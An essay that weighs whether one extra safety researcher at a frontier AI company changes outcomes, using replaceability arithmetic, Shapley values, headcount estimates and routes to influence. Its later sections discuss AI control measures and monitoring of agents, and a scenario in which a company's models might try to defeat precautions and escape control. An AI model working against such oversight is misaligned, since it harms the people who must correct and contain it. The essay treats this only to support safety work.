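# How Much One More Safety Researcher Changes, and Whether a Small Chance Justifies a Career

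## The question and the terms needed to answer it

AI safety research aims to keep artificial intelligence systems from harming people, whether through everyday faults or a catastrophe that kills humanity or permanently takes away its control over its future. Universities, non-profit organisations and frontier AI companies all do this research. Frontier AI companies are the firms that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. An engineer who fears such a catastrophe and has an offer from a safety team at one of these companies has to judge whether one more researcher there would change anything that matters.

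People who share that fear give opposite advice. Some tell engineers never to take any job at a frontier AI company. They think no company is on course to solve the hard problems of controlling machines more capable than people, and that one more safety researcher, however sincere, will not improve the odds by much. Defenders of such jobs answer that a small improvement is enough. If the companies have even a 20 per cent chance of solving these problems, they argue, one person who raised it to 20.01 per cent would have done something extraordinary.

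The disagreement has grown more public since Anthropic sold shares on the stock market in November 2026. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company drew most of its early staff from the AI safety community, and that some prominent members of that community now regard it as a threat. On the day trading began, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its San Francisco headquarters, including Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from the company in September over safety concerns. A spokesperson told Nolan that Anthropic still wants to get AI companies to compete on safety. Safety researchers are divided, so someone weighing an offer cannot settle the matter by asking what they think.

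The claim that one researcher will not improve the odds by much is compatible with the claim that an improvement of 0.01 of a percentage point would be extraordinary. Two people can agree on that figure and still disagree about whether the job is worth taking, because they value the effect differently. The sceptic sees the chance of failure fall from 80 per cent to 79.99 per cent, which leaves the world in almost exactly the same danger. The defender multiplies the same reduction by the number of people who could die.

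They may also disagree about other things. Many sceptics put the chance of success far below 20 per cent. Some also believe that safety hires do harm by helping a company build dangerous systems sooner. Those who use the 0.01 figure offer it only as an example of what one person might achieve, and do not derive it from anything. Nobody can measure it directly, because we cannot observe what would have happened if the engineer had not taken the job.

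### What "making a difference" can mean

Suppose the engineer takes the job and develops a test that reveals when an AI model is hiding a dangerous ability. Researchers elsewhere start to use the test, so she has made a difference to research.

Her effect on the company depends on what its managers do when a model fails the test. They may hold the model back and retrain it, or release it on schedule with a paragraph about the test in the accompanying documents. If they release it, her research is just as good, but the company has released the model just as it would have without her.

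Research also prevents a catastrophe only if the model that the managers held back would have caused one, no other safeguard would have caught the problem in time, and no rival firm releases something equally dangerous a few months later. Most good safety research, including most research that companies use, will never meet all of these conditions. It may still be worth doing, since AI systems can harm people in many ways short of catastrophe, but its value then depends on reducing those smaller harms.

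Much of the argument about safety jobs is confused because the two sides have different achievements in mind. Even firm opponents of working at these companies tend to grant that the companies' safety teams have published valuable research, but they deny that the research changes what the companies do. A list of papers doesn't answer that objection. Counting papers can also understate what an employee achieves, because someone who talks her managers out of a reckless release may have nothing to publish.

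It helps to distinguish research output from the safety outcome, meaning what an organisation's systems end up doing to people. The engineer's effect on either one is the difference between what happens if she takes the job and what would happen if she did not. Economists and philosophers call this her counterfactual impact. It can be much smaller than the amount of work she does, for example if somebody equally good would have filled the post.

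### Measuring a small change

The marginal researcher is one more researcher added to those already at work. The average researcher's effect is the effect of the whole field divided by the number of people in it. People giving career advice can easily mistake the average researcher's effect for the marginal researcher's, and the two can differ greatly.

Suppose the work of a field of 1,100 people has raised the chance of success from 9 per cent to 20 per cent. Divided equally, those 11 percentage points come to 0.01 of a point per person. The defenders' modest-sounding figure is therefore the average member's contribution if the field has more than doubled humanity's chances, which is a strong assumption. If the field has only raised the chance from 19 per cent to 20 per cent, the average contribution is about 0.0009 of a point, one-eleventh as much.

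A new hire may contribute less than the average researcher, because earlier arrivals have probably taken the most promising problems and experienced staff have limited time to supervise newcomers. She may also contribute much more. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, describes talent as often "heavy-tailed", meaning that the best performers are considerably more productive than their peers. Where that holds, a few people produce much of the total and hardly anyone is close to the average. Dividing the total by the headcount therefore gives the engineer only a starting point for estimating what she would contribute in this particular post.

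A change in probability can also be stated in absolute or relative terms. Going from 20 to 20.01 per cent is an absolute change of 0.01 percentage points, or 1 in 10,000. It is also a relative increase of 0.05 per cent in the chance of success, and a relative reduction of 0.0125 per cent in the chance of failure. All three descriptions are correct, but they are not interchangeable when the starting probability changes. If the chance of success were 1 per cent, a relative increase of 0.05 per cent would add only 0.0005 percentage points, or 1 in 200,000. The claim that a researcher "improves our odds by 0.05 per cent" is therefore unclear unless it comes with the starting odds and the kind of change meant. Percentage points are the safer unit, because the value of a change depends on its absolute size.

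That value is usually worked out as an expected value: the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, and the results added together. In the simplest version, success means that all of the roughly 8 billion people alive survive and failure means that none do. Without the engineer, the expected number of survivors is 20 per cent of 8 billion, or 1,600,000,000. With her it is 20.01 per cent, or 1,600,800,000. The difference is her contribution:

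0.0001 × 8,000,000,000 = 800,000 expected lives.

The figure of 800,000 lives is an average over two possible outcomes. If the job can only help, there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that her decision prevents the catastrophe and saves everyone. Otherwise, it makes no difference to whether the catastrophe happens. Some philosophers doubt that such an average should guide anyone's decisions when the probability is so small.

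The 8 billion is a simplification too. In some of the futures that worry safety researchers, people survive but permanently lose control of their affairs, and counting these as 8 billion deaths overstates the loss of life. The figure also leaves out everyone who might be born later, which on many ethical views understates what is at stake, perhaps enormously. A reader who rejects the exact total can substitute another number of lives and use the same method. The 0.0001 is much harder to estimate, and any error in it changes the answer in proportion. If the true change is a hundred times smaller, the answer is 8,000 lives.

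### How many people do this work

The size of the field affects both the average contribution and how much a newcomer can add. 80,000 Hours estimates that the number of people working full time to reduce risks from advanced AI grew from a few dozen in 2017 to over a thousand by 2025.

The more exact figure of 1,100 comes from a September 2025 tally of organisations, which counted about 600 full-time equivalents in technical research and 500 in policy, governance, advocacy and similar work. The comparable total for 2022 was about 400. These figures are still rough, because they rely on a search for organisations and on guesses, made largely from their websites, about how many staff work on safety. The tally listed 10 technical safety staff at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university group, but a researcher there put the number at about 18. It also omitted many Chinese groups. It may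 have overcounted elsewhere. It listed 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but a staff member there thought that perhaps a quarter of the centre's work belonged in the tally.

Broader definitions give larger numbers. 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* estimates that "only a few thousand people" are working on the most important challenges from AI. Two organisations that support newcomers to the field, Kairos and Constellation, estimated that fellowships would train around 2,000 safety researchers in 2026, according to 80,000 Hours. Not all of them will stay, but the figure of 1,100 is probably too low by now.

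The figures for the companies themselves are less reliable because the companies do not release them. When they declined to give the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson their numbers, she turned to Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, which searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles for staff doing safety work. It found 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, a little over 3 per cent of their more than 11,000 employees. These numbers come from *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, Mint's reprint of Olson's (2026) column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*.

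OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all told Olson that the estimates were too low, though none supplied a better one. Anthropic objected to its own figure of 119, saying that safety work runs through all its key teams. The objection has some merit, since public profiles often give vague job titles. But Glass.ai's search was also generous, covering people on temporary fellowships and participants in bug bounty schemes, which pay people for finding flaws. The September 2025 tally, which defined safety research more narrowly, found only 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic. Hiring between the two counts may explain some of the gap, but much of it probably reflects different definitions of a safety researcher.

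Total employment is easier to establish. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* by the newsletter writer thezvi, which takes the number from the document the company filed before selling its shares. Dividing the March safety count of 119 by this total would suggest a safety share of about 2 per cent, but that figure is unreliable because the safety teams have presumably been hiring since March too.

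A new safety researcher at a company of this kind might be one of about a hundred safety staff, one of several thousand employees, and one of 1,100 or more people in the wider field. None of these fractions measures her influence, but they show how a calculation can go wrong if her fairly large share of the safety team is used as her share of the company's decisions.

### The running example

Suppose an engineer is offered a safety job at a large AI company. Before she decides, the chance of success, meaning the probability that advanced AI is developed without a catastrophe, is 20 per cent. The field has 1,100 people. A friend tells her that accepting the job would raise the chance of success to 20.01 per cent. All these numbers are illustrative, and the friend's figure is a claim for her to test.

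The 20 per cent figure is more pessimistic than the view of most people in the field. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers concerned with existential risk gave a median estimate of 25 per cent for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, which leaves a 75 per cent chance of avoiding both. But their answers ranged from 5 to 95 per cent, and people who had already chosen to work on the problem are not a neutral sample. The example keeps 20 per cent because that is the figure in the original argument.

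To get from the offer to a decision, the engineer has to take these steps:

1. Work out what would happen if she declined, including who would fill the post.
2. Trace how her work could alter what the company does, and compare the result with what people in similar positions have managed.
3. Convert that effect into a change in the chance of success, in percentage points.
4. Ask whether the change could go in the wrong direction.
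5. Decide whether expected value should settle the choice when the probability is so small.
6. Compare the post with the other work open to her.

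## What would happen if you turned the job down

If the engineer declines, the company will probably offer the job to the next person on its list. The difference she makes by accepting therefore depends on how well that person would have done the job and on what that person does instead. She can easily overlook both, because she will probably never meet whoever came second.

### Estimating the difference one acceptance makes

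She can estimate her replaceability, meaning how far someone else would have done the same work, in four steps:

1. Judge how likely the post is to stay empty. Some employers would sooner leave a desk vacant, or spend the salary on something else, than take their second choice. A vacancy that lasts six months in a two-year post counts as one-quarter empty.
2. Work out who would fill it. That could be the runner-up from the same shortlist, or an engineer whom the company moves across from a product team.
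3. Compare that person's work with her own. The replacement may do better than she would, since employers sometimes choose the wrong candidate.
4. Ask what that person does after losing the post to her, and how much of it would have happened anyway.

Let v be the chance that the post stays empty, and q the value of the replacement's work as a share of hers. Let d be the value that the displaced person adds elsewhere, again as a share of hers. The share of her work that counts as her counterfactual impact is then:

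f = 1 − (1 − v)(q − d)

The 1 stands for everything she would do in the post. If she declines, there is a probability of 1 − v that somebody else does the job and the company gets q without her, so she subtracts q. If she accepts, that person is free to add d somewhere else, so she adds d back. If nobody else would have taken the post, she displaces nobody and neither correction applies.

80,000 Hours' *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs*, a 2020 podcast interview with the charity's co-founder, calls this share the "replaceability factor". Todd's example is a doctor who seems to save 100 lives but whose presence accounts for only 10 of them, a factor of 10 per cent. He admits that the name is confusing, because people who are hard to replace have a high factor.

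Suppose, for illustration, that the engineer's work in the post would be worth 100 units. If she declines, there is a one-in-eight chance that the company will leave the post empty. Otherwise it will hire a runner-up whose work would be worth 90 units. The company can therefore expect seven-eighths of 90, or 78.75 units, without her, so she adds 21.25 units there by accepting. She also has a seven-in-eight chance of freeing a runner-up to add 10 units in another job, which is worth 8.75 units on average. Her total is 30 units out of 100, a factor of 0.30.

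The factor moves a long way when the circumstances change. These cases are illustrative too:

| Situation | v | q | d | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many near-identical applicants, no other openings | 0 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.05 |
| The case just worked | 0.125 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.30 |
| The runner-up is half as good | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 |
| The runner-up finds a job almost as useful | 0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.90 |
| The company hires everyone who meets its standard | 1 | – | – | 1.00 |
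| The runner-up would have been better | 0 | 1.1 | 0 | −0.10 |

Before deciding, the engineer also has to subtract what she herself would have accomplished in her next-best job, because none of these figures accounts for it.

### Where the displaced candidate goes

The hardest term to estimate is d, because it depends on how a chain of replacements ends. The runner-up may take a job from somebody else, who then takes a job from a fourth person. In his thesis, *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, Todd (2012) criticised what he called the "simple analysis" of replaceability for stopping at the first replacement.

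Suppose there are three equally useful posts and three people to fill them: the engineer, whose work is worth 100 units, and two others, whose work is worth 90 and 80. If she stays out of the field, the other two fill two posts, the third stays empty, and the total is 170. If she joins, all three posts are filled and the total is 270. She adds 100 units, her full output, even though the company would have filled her particular post without her.

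Now suppose the field has only two posts. Without her, the other two people fill them and produce 170 units. With her, the weakest of the three leaves the field and the total is 190, so she adds 20. When the number of posts is fixed, a newcomer adds the difference between her own output and that of whoever ends up without a post.

Todd told 80,000 Hours that two effects of taking a job tend to balance. You free a capable person for other work if you are easy to replace, and you do work that nobody else would have done if you are hard to replace. His interviewer, Arden Koehler, objected that if the world has only a hundred good openings, the hundred-and-first person has no good opening to take. Todd accepted that this makes people more replaceable, but added that a displaced candidate can always earn money and donate some of it.

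The people in the chain may also want different things, which complicates the estimate. *Replaceability with differing priorities* points out that someone who takes a post an equally suitable person would have filled may mostly advance the priorities of the people she displaces. If the runner-up leaves safety research for a team that makes models more capable, the engineer may regard d as negative. Setting it at −0.1 in the worked case, with everything else unchanged, lowers her factor from 0.30 to 0.125.

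### The early argument and the retreat from it

Much of the early discussion was about doctors. *Replaceability* (2012), a blog post, imagines a surgeon who would perform about 4,000 life-saving operations in her career. If she quits at 47, the hospital hires someone else, and other surgeons save the 2,000 patients she would have treated. Her effect is therefore the difference between how many people she would save and how many her replacement would. If she would save 4,400 people and her replacement 4,000, her choice of career saves 400 lives. If she would save only 3,600, her choice leads to 400 more deaths.

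MacAskill (2013), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, used the same reasoning to argue that an altruistic graduate can often do more good by earning a high salary and donating much of it than by working for a charity. His imaginary graduate, Sophie, saves ten lives a week as a charity worker, but her replacement would have saved nine, so she saves only one more life a week than if she had turned the job down. If she took a high-paying job instead, almost none of the money she gave would have been donated without her, because few of the people who might have had that job would have donated much.

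The nine-out-of-ten figure had little effect on MacAskill's overall estimate. For that estimate, he assumed that half the benefit of the charity job would happen anyway, and that a donor could pay for two charity workers at organisations ten times as cost-effective as the one she would have joined. Multiplying 2 by 10 and dividing by 0.5, he concluded that the donor does 40 times as much good. Without the adjustment for replaceability, she would still do 20 times as much. In a footnote, he warned that replacement can be much more complicated than in his example.

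Some readers drew a stronger conclusion from the argument. *The Bittersweetness of Replaceability* describes how its author, who had planned to study infectious diseases, first took the argument to mean that accepting a research post would only displace applicants who were roughly as good. The author became deeply depressed for a time while finishing a degree that no longer seemed useful.

In 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), Todd wrote that the charity had sometimes given the impression in its early days that a person's direct impact is typically near zero. He apologised, and worried that this had put people off jobs at high-impact organisations, including 80,000 Hours itself.

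He retreated mainly because the argument establishes only that people's true impact is smaller than it looks, not how much smaller. An employer may find nobody else at the same salary, the best candidate may be far better than the second, and the displaced person may go on to do something useful. The same reasoning applies to harmful jobs, which the charity had partly defended on the ground that someone else would do them. Even if that halved the harm a person caused by taking such a job, the remaining harm would still be large if the original harm was large.

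By 2020 Todd was willing to guess that the correction averages about 0.5 across the job market, which Koehler called "suspiciously convenient". Todd also told 80,000 Hours that people choosing a career should worry less about replaceability than about how much good the organisation does and how well the job suits them, since a factor of two is small beside the other uncertainties. That advice is sensible for someone whose factor is near a half, but not for someone in the first row of the table, where the correction removes 95 per cent of the apparent impact.

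### Evidence from sudden deaths

Economists studying what an organisation loses when a person is gone get a cleaner comparison from unexpected deaths than from ordinary resignations. They can't learn much from resignations because people often leave firms that are already in trouble.

In *How Substitutable Are Workers?*, Jäger, Heining and Lazarus (2024) used German social security records to study 33,983 worker deaths between 1980 and 2007. They included only full-time workers under 65 who were employed at firms with 3 to 30 full-time employees and had no hospital stay or long sick leave in the previous five years. They matched each firm with a similar one that had a surviving worker of the same age and sex as the worker who died, with similar education and earnings, and compared how the two firms developed.

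At the first annual count after the death, the firms had on average 0.34 fewer workers than they would otherwise have had. A year later the gap was 0.12, and after that it was indistinguishable from zero. The firms hired on average 0.40 extra workers in the first year, 0.23 in the second and 0.08 in the third. Many of the people who died would have left within five years anyway, since only about 57 per cent of their living counterparts were still at the same firm by then.

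If each count is a fair average for its year, a death reduced these firms' staffing by a little under half a person-year. For a three-year post, that corresponds to a v of about 0.15.

But refilling the post was expensive. The surviving colleagues' pay rose by about 0.6 per cent in the following year, which would not happen if a firm could easily hire an equally good worker from outside. Jäger and colleagues used this and related effects to estimate that replacing a worker costs between 65 and 278 per cent of that worker's annual salary, depending on the assumptions. Surveys of firms usually give a cost closer to one month's pay. When a manager died, colleagues' pay tended to fall, especially for those in other occupations. That would make sense if their work depended on the manager's, but the estimates are imprecise.

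The records contain no suitable measure of what the firms produced, so they are useful for estimating v but much less so for q. The new recruits were older and more experienced than the people these firms would otherwise have hired, which suggests that the firms tried to find a close match. We don't know whether the recruits did the work as well.

Only part of this applies to the engineer. The German workers had been at their firms for about nine years on average and knew things no newcomer could. When a candidate declines an offer, the company loses nobody it has trained and still has its shortlist, so it should be less affected. A company with thousands of employees can also move people between teams, which a workshop with 14 cannot. But few people have the skills for safety research. In the German study, the effects on colleagues' pay were somewhat larger where the dead worker's occupation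 was scarce locally, but those differences were not statistically significant.

Staff numbers also don't measure what a person contributes to other people's work. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010) followed the co-authors of 112 eminent academic scientists who died early and unexpectedly. The co-authors' quality-adjusted publication rates fell by 5 to 8 per cent on average, and the decline lasted.

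Losing the stars' ideas seems to have hurt their co-authors more than losing their contacts. Those who worked on the most similar topics lost the most, according to UC San Diego, which quoted Graff Zivin as saying that stars "infuse their scientific field with fresh ideas". *Attack Resilience of the Evolving Scientific Collaboration Network* compared the collaborators of dead stars with those of stars who were still active, and found that the two groups' co-author networks developed in much the same way.

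The death of a star scientist can hurt their collaborators without hurting the field. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) found that after a star died, collaborators published less on the star's subject but outsiders published more, and the outsiders' papers were disproportionately likely to be highly cited. Different work fills some of the gap a dominant researcher leaves, and it may occasionally be better.

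The study of co-authors is a reason for a safety team to count influence on colleagues as part of the job. A researcher who raised the output of ten close colleagues by 5 per cent each would add half a person's work. But the scientists in the study were stars with long-standing collaborators, and a new hire usually has neither that standing nor those relationships. The runner-up would also have influenced colleagues, so the engineer can count only the difference between their effects.

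### How hard safety posts are to fill

Todd described to 80,000 Hours two kinds of job market in which the engineer's refusal would have very different effects. The number of barristers in the UK is fixed, he said, and far more people want the work than can have it, so an individual barrister is highly replaceable. A young organisation growing as fast as its managers can recruit may hire everyone who meets its standard, so someone who turns it down leaves it one person short, perhaps for years.

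Safety teams have some features of both. Applications to MATS, a large programme that trains AI safety researchers, reportedly grow 1.8-fold each year, while the number of working researchers grows 1.25-fold. Those figures are second-hand, and it is unclear whom the second one includes. If both rates held for three years, applications would rise almost sixfold and the workforce would roughly double, so the number of applications per working researcher would about triple.

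That gap fits two opposite explanations, and the growth rates alone can't show which is right. If most applicants lack the necessary ability, good researchers are scarce and the engineer is hard to replace. If many applicants are good enough but the field has too few jobs or experienced supervisors for them, she is easy to replace, and the runner-up may not find useful work elsewhere.

In 2020 Todd thought the organisations he knew were short of managers and of people with particular skills, including technical AI safety. Recent graduates without such skills were already finding it harder to get a job than in 2016. The supply of newcomers has grown a good deal since, as the estimate of 2,000 fellowship places for 2026 suggests. Junior posts have probably not become harder to fill, but posts that need years of research experience may have.

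Employers' valuations of their staff suggest that suitable candidates are scarce. When 80,000 Hours surveyed organisations working on its priority problems, the organisations typically valued their most recent hires at hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, more than most of those people could have donated from a well-paid job. But as Todd pointed out to 80,000 Hours, the organisations had already chosen and trained these employees. They would presumably have valued a candidate who had not started less highly.

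The engineer may be hard to replace even if many people applied. If ability is heavy-tailed, a larger pool tends to widen the gap between the top two candidates, whereas under a bell curve it would narrow the gap. Todd has seen large differences between leading candidates, and thinks it plausible that the best would sometimes achieve twice as much as the person who would otherwise get the job. But interviews and work tests are imperfect, and the less accurately they predict future research, the less the engineer can infer from having come first.

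The simplest approach, which 80,000 Hours recommends, is for the candidate to ask the employer what it would do if it could not hire her. But a recruiter who wants her to accept has a reason to call her irreplaceable, so narrower questions are better. She could ask how long the job has been open, whether the team has a fixed number of positions, and whether another finalist met the standard.

### When several people are each necessary

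So far the engineer has compared two worlds that differ only in her decision. When a result depends on several people at once, measuring each person's effect this way and adding up the effects gives odd totals.

Suppose a manager uses the result of her test for hidden dangerous abilities to stop a release. The manager needs the test as grounds to act, and the company would ignore the result if the manager were not there. If stopping the release is worth 100 units, her counterfactual impact is 100, because all of that value would be lost without her. The manager's is also 100, for the same reason. Their impacts add up to 200, although stopping the release is worth only 100.

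Counterfactual impacts can also add up to less than the total. If two researchers would each have found the same flaw in time, removing either one changes nothing, but the company would have missed the flaw if it had hired neither. The sum can differ from the total because each counterfactual impact describes the removal of one person while everyone else stays.

In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way of dividing the total. His method adds people one at a time and credits each with whatever their arrival adds. Each person's share is the average of their credits over every possible order. These shares, called Shapley values, always sum to the total. In the case of the test and the manager, the first to arrive adds nothing and the second adds 100, so each gets 50.

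The shares differ when the people are not equally important. Suppose the engineer would achieve 20 alone, the manager 40 alone, and the two of them 100 together. The engineer adds 20 if she comes first and 60 if she comes second, so her Shapley value is the average, 40. The manager adds 40 or 80, for a Shapley value of 60. Their counterfactual impacts are 60 and 80, which sum to 140, more than the 100 they achieve together.

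A person deciding for herself should normally use counterfactual impact. In the earlier case, where both people are necessary, suppose the engineer could achieve 70 units on her own in another job and the manager will stay either way. If the engineer compared 70 with her Shapley value of 50, she would leave, and the world would get 70 units instead of 100.

The answer changes if the manager could also achieve 70 elsewhere and the two of them can plan together. If each assumed the other would stay, each would compare 100 with 70 and stay too, but together they would achieve 140 if both left. A group that can coordinate should therefore compare the total each joint plan would achieve. Shapley values do not count the same success twice, so the group can use them to share credit afterwards, or to judge whether several grants to the same project were each worth the money.

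A careers charity is in the group's position even though it advises people individually. If it told every applicant that someone else would do the job, and they all turned the job down as a result, nobody would be left to do it.

### The factor for the running example

Counterfactual impact is the right measure for the engineer because she has one offer and cannot coordinate with the other candidates. As in the case worked earlier, there is a one-in-eight chance that the post stays empty if she declines, the runner-up would do the job 90 per cent as well, and the candidate she displaces if she accepts adds 10 per cent as much elsewhere. Her factor is therefore 30 per cent, meaning that the equivalent of 30 per cent of her work would not otherwise be done.

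This is a judgement, not a measurement, as is the 30 per cent in a career calculator discussed later. The one-in-eight chance is close to the rough figure from the German firms, but those firms were not hiring safety researchers. The comparison with the runner-up is a guess, and it matters more. The factor rises to about 48 per cent if the runner-up would do 70 per cent as well as she would, instead of 90, and falls to about 21 per cent if the runner-up would do just as well.

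She also needs to ask her friend whether the claimed 0.01 of a percentage point counts everything she would do in the job or only what she would add over the runner-up. If it counts everything, her own contribution is 0.003 of a point, or 3 in 100,000. If it already allows for the runner-up, she should use the figure unchanged, because applying the factor would make the same correction twice.

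## How one researcher can affect what a company does

The engineer's factor of 30 per cent is a share of her work, and that work still has to change what the company does. She might do this by developing a safety method that the company adopts, putting outsiders' research into practice, or doing safety chores that nobody else would do. She might also produce evidence that changes a decision about a release, change her colleagues' minds, or warn people outside. Any of these efforts can fail while she stays busy and well regarded, so she needs to know how to recognise failure.

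Rohin Shah, who leads work on AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, described several of these routes in an interview with 80,000 Hours recorded in December 2025. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, would match people across most intellectual work, and alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. Shah was speaking for himself, mostly about his employer, which he has reasons to view favorably. But he has had to get safety measures into a real product, unlike many people who argue about these jobs.

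### Getting a safety measure into use

Google DeepMind has to make a single model, Gemini, meet perhaps a hundred requirements at once, such as following instructions, behaving safely, answering quickly and speaking many languages. Shah told 80,000 Hours that a change meant to improve one of these can unexpectedly damage others. The company could do many things to improve safety, but only a few at a time. Shah suggests treating AI companies as apathetic, even though he thinks they care. Whoever proposes a safety measure has to explain exactly what to do and why it will not hurt anything else.

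If the engineer develops her own method, it therefore has to work on the company's real models, and she has to measure its side effects as carefully as its benefits. She also needs the team that owns the relevant part of the system to agree to the change. Her chances are better if the method works outside the model, as some filters do, because engineers can change a filter without retraining the model, though filters can't fix every problem. This route is failing if colleagues praise her papers but no product uses the method a year later. It may also be failing if the company adopts only methods that make its models easier to sell, since it had a reason to develop those without her.

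She could instead bring in methods from outside. Shah's main example is work by Redwood Research, a non-profit, on AI control, which means precautions designed to work even if a model tries to get round them. His team already planned to monitor its models, but Redwood's way of judging how well such precautions work influenced him a good deal. Wiblin, who interviewed him, summarises the bottleneck at Google DeepMind as implementation, not ideas. Shah said his team increasingly needs people who "just want to do the obvious thing and land it". This work involves more software engineering and less machine-learning research than before, although someone still has to judge whether the safeguard works.

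Published research usually reports a result from an experiment, and somebody who knows the company's systems has to find out whether the result holds there and what the method breaks. Some opponents of these jobs argue that the company's ordinary engineers could do without safety researchers if outsiders wrote a reliable manual. Perhaps they could, but published research is seldom a manual. An engineer who takes this route needs useful research to bring in, access to the systems it concerns, and a manager who counts the work as an achievement. If she is still circulating summaries of outside papers after a year and no team has changed anything, the route isn't working. Where it does work, it may also raise her factor, because a runner-up who is equally good at research but mainly wants to publish could do much less of this work.

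Safety chores are even further from research. Companies increasingly use AI agents, models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. Somebody has to read the alerts when an agent does something suspicious, rerun old tests on new models, and trim the list of files and tools each agent can use. Shah called this kind of work very nascent, which suggests plenty remains to be done.

A chore is worth most when nobody else would do it. An engineer who takes one on needs permission, and patience for work that may not win her a promotion. The obvious sign of failure is a pile of unread alerts. If her checks stop whenever she goes on holiday, they may be useful but will not continue after she leaves, so she should hand them to a team or automate them.

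### Changing a release decision

Suppose the engineer's test shows that a new model is hiding a dangerous ability. Shah's team at Google DeepMind could not veto the launch. He told 80,000 Hours that if he thinks something is wrong, he goes to his manager, Anca Dragan, who co-leads the later stages of Gemini's training. If she agrees, she goes one level higher and recommends against launching. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, can overrule them. Shah thinks it is unhealthy for safety staff to see themselves as the company's adversaries, and he sees his job as giving decision-makers the right information.

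Information is enough only if the people who receive it are willing to act. If three managers in turn have to accept the engineer's warning, and each has a 50% chance of doing so, it gets through one time in eight. Those odds are illustrative, and a very clear result would make all three managers more likely to accept the warning.

A researcher's evidence counts for more if the company decided beforehand what result would stop a launch. Google DeepMind tests models before every launch for harms such as helping to write suicide notes or inciting violence, and Shah said it will not launch a model if its results are bad enough. For dangerous capabilities, it may rely on tests of an earlier model, with thresholds low enough to leave a safety margin. An employee who designs such a test, or persuades the company to lower a threshold, can affect many releases without arguing over each one. But managers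 can change thresholds, and Shah doubts that a company's promises bind it. He cites Anthropic, which softened commitments in its safety policy, a change he mostly approved of.

Companies want to launch as soon as a model is ready, so requiring tests before launch favors quick tests over thorough ones. Shah said safety staff can push for more time, but not for an unlimited amount. The engineer has reason to worry if her results regularly arrive after managers have fixed the release date, or if a threshold changes when a model approaches it. One release over her objections proves little, because she may have been wrong, but a series of them is a stronger sign of a problem, particularly if no manager can tell her what result would have led to a delay.

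### Changing colleagues' minds

Google DeepMind used to survey its researchers about the risks of AI and ask what had changed their minds about safety. Shah told 80,000 Hours that all but one named an improvement in what AI could do, such as the release of GPT-4. Apart from that one, nobody seems to have credited a colleague's argument. People don't always know who influenced them, and Shah was speaking from memory, but a newcomer who hopes to persuade colleagues by argument should expect slow progress. She may do better just after a new model has surprised everyone, when colleagues are already reconsidering their views.

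To influence a company's decisions, a researcher will need a reputation for sound technical work and regular contact with the people who make them, and it helps to have allies. Some safety advocates think that if a dozen respected employees at one company spoke openly about the danger, it would change what their colleagues feel able to say. A new hire can join such a group, but she would need other employees to speak up too.

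A researcher who tries to change a company by persuading her colleagues is failing if they agree with her in conversation but keep making the same decisions. If her own views drift towards the company's and no new evidence explains the change, the company is influencing her instead. She is more likely to notice this drift if she wrote down her views before she started.

### Warning people outside

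Some people take these jobs partly so that they can raise the alarm if a company conceals an imminent danger. Opponents accept that such a person could be valuable, but point to three limits on what a new recruit can expect to do.

Companies fear leaks, so they are likely to reserve their most sensitive information for senior staff and to restrict it further as the stakes rise. Some people already inside these companies say privately that they would speak out if they saw an imminent danger, and a newcomer is unlikely to see one before they do.

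She can also probably give only one warning, because even where the law stops a company from dismissing her, managers can move her away from sensitive work. She therefore has to decide when to give it, and if she waits for better evidence, she may speak too late.

The evidence may not persuade outsiders either. There may never be a single event that marks the point of danger, and evidence that alarms a specialist can look like a technical disagreement to a legislator. Opponents add that much alarming evidence is already public, so it is hard to know what further fact would count as proof.

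The limit on access is the most serious one for someone deciding whether to accept a first job, though it weakens if she stays and is promoted. The second limit matters less when several employees are willing to speak, because they can confirm each other's reports. Evidence that outsiders can check would help more with the third limit than a statement of concern. Shah would like independent evaluators to have regular access to companies and enough time to understand the details. An employee who helped arrange that could keep outsiders informed without using up her one warning.

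One sign that she is losing this way to influence the company is that she learns about important models only when the public does. Another is that she keeps raising her standard for what would justify speaking up.

### Ten worried employees at a careless company

Most of these routes depend on managers who are willing to listen. In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research considered what safety staff could do without such managers. He wrote the essay partly because he thought safety researchers focused their plans too much on careful companies with time to spare.

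He says a careful developer would want less than a 1 per cent chance that its AI systems escape its control in their first year of use, and less than a 5 per cent chance even if a model were trying hard to defeat the precautions. He expects competition to make standards like these unlikely. In his scenario, the company occasionally talks about the risks of AI but, apart from ten employees, does not take seriously the possibility that its own models will work against it.

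The ten could gather evidence of the danger to make the company more willing to act, install safety measures, or try to produce a model that people could reasonably trust to take over some of the work. Shlegeris concentrates on the safety measures. He assumes that the company, like many start-ups, lets employees work on what they think is worthwhile. But the ten have little political capital, and the company will give them this freedom only while that is easier than firing them.

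Their measures must therefore use little computing power, because the team has a small budget for it, which he sometimes imagines as 3 per cent of the company's total. They must also place almost no burden on anyone else, because the company will reverse any measure that makes other people's work harder. Anything that touches another team's work has to be very simple, though the ten can make whatever they run entirely by themselves as elaborate as they like.

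Shlegeris concludes that "ten is much better than zero". He argues that ten really thoughtful staff could substantially reduce the danger from their company, and that every major AI developer should therefore have at least some people like them. He does not quantify the reduction.

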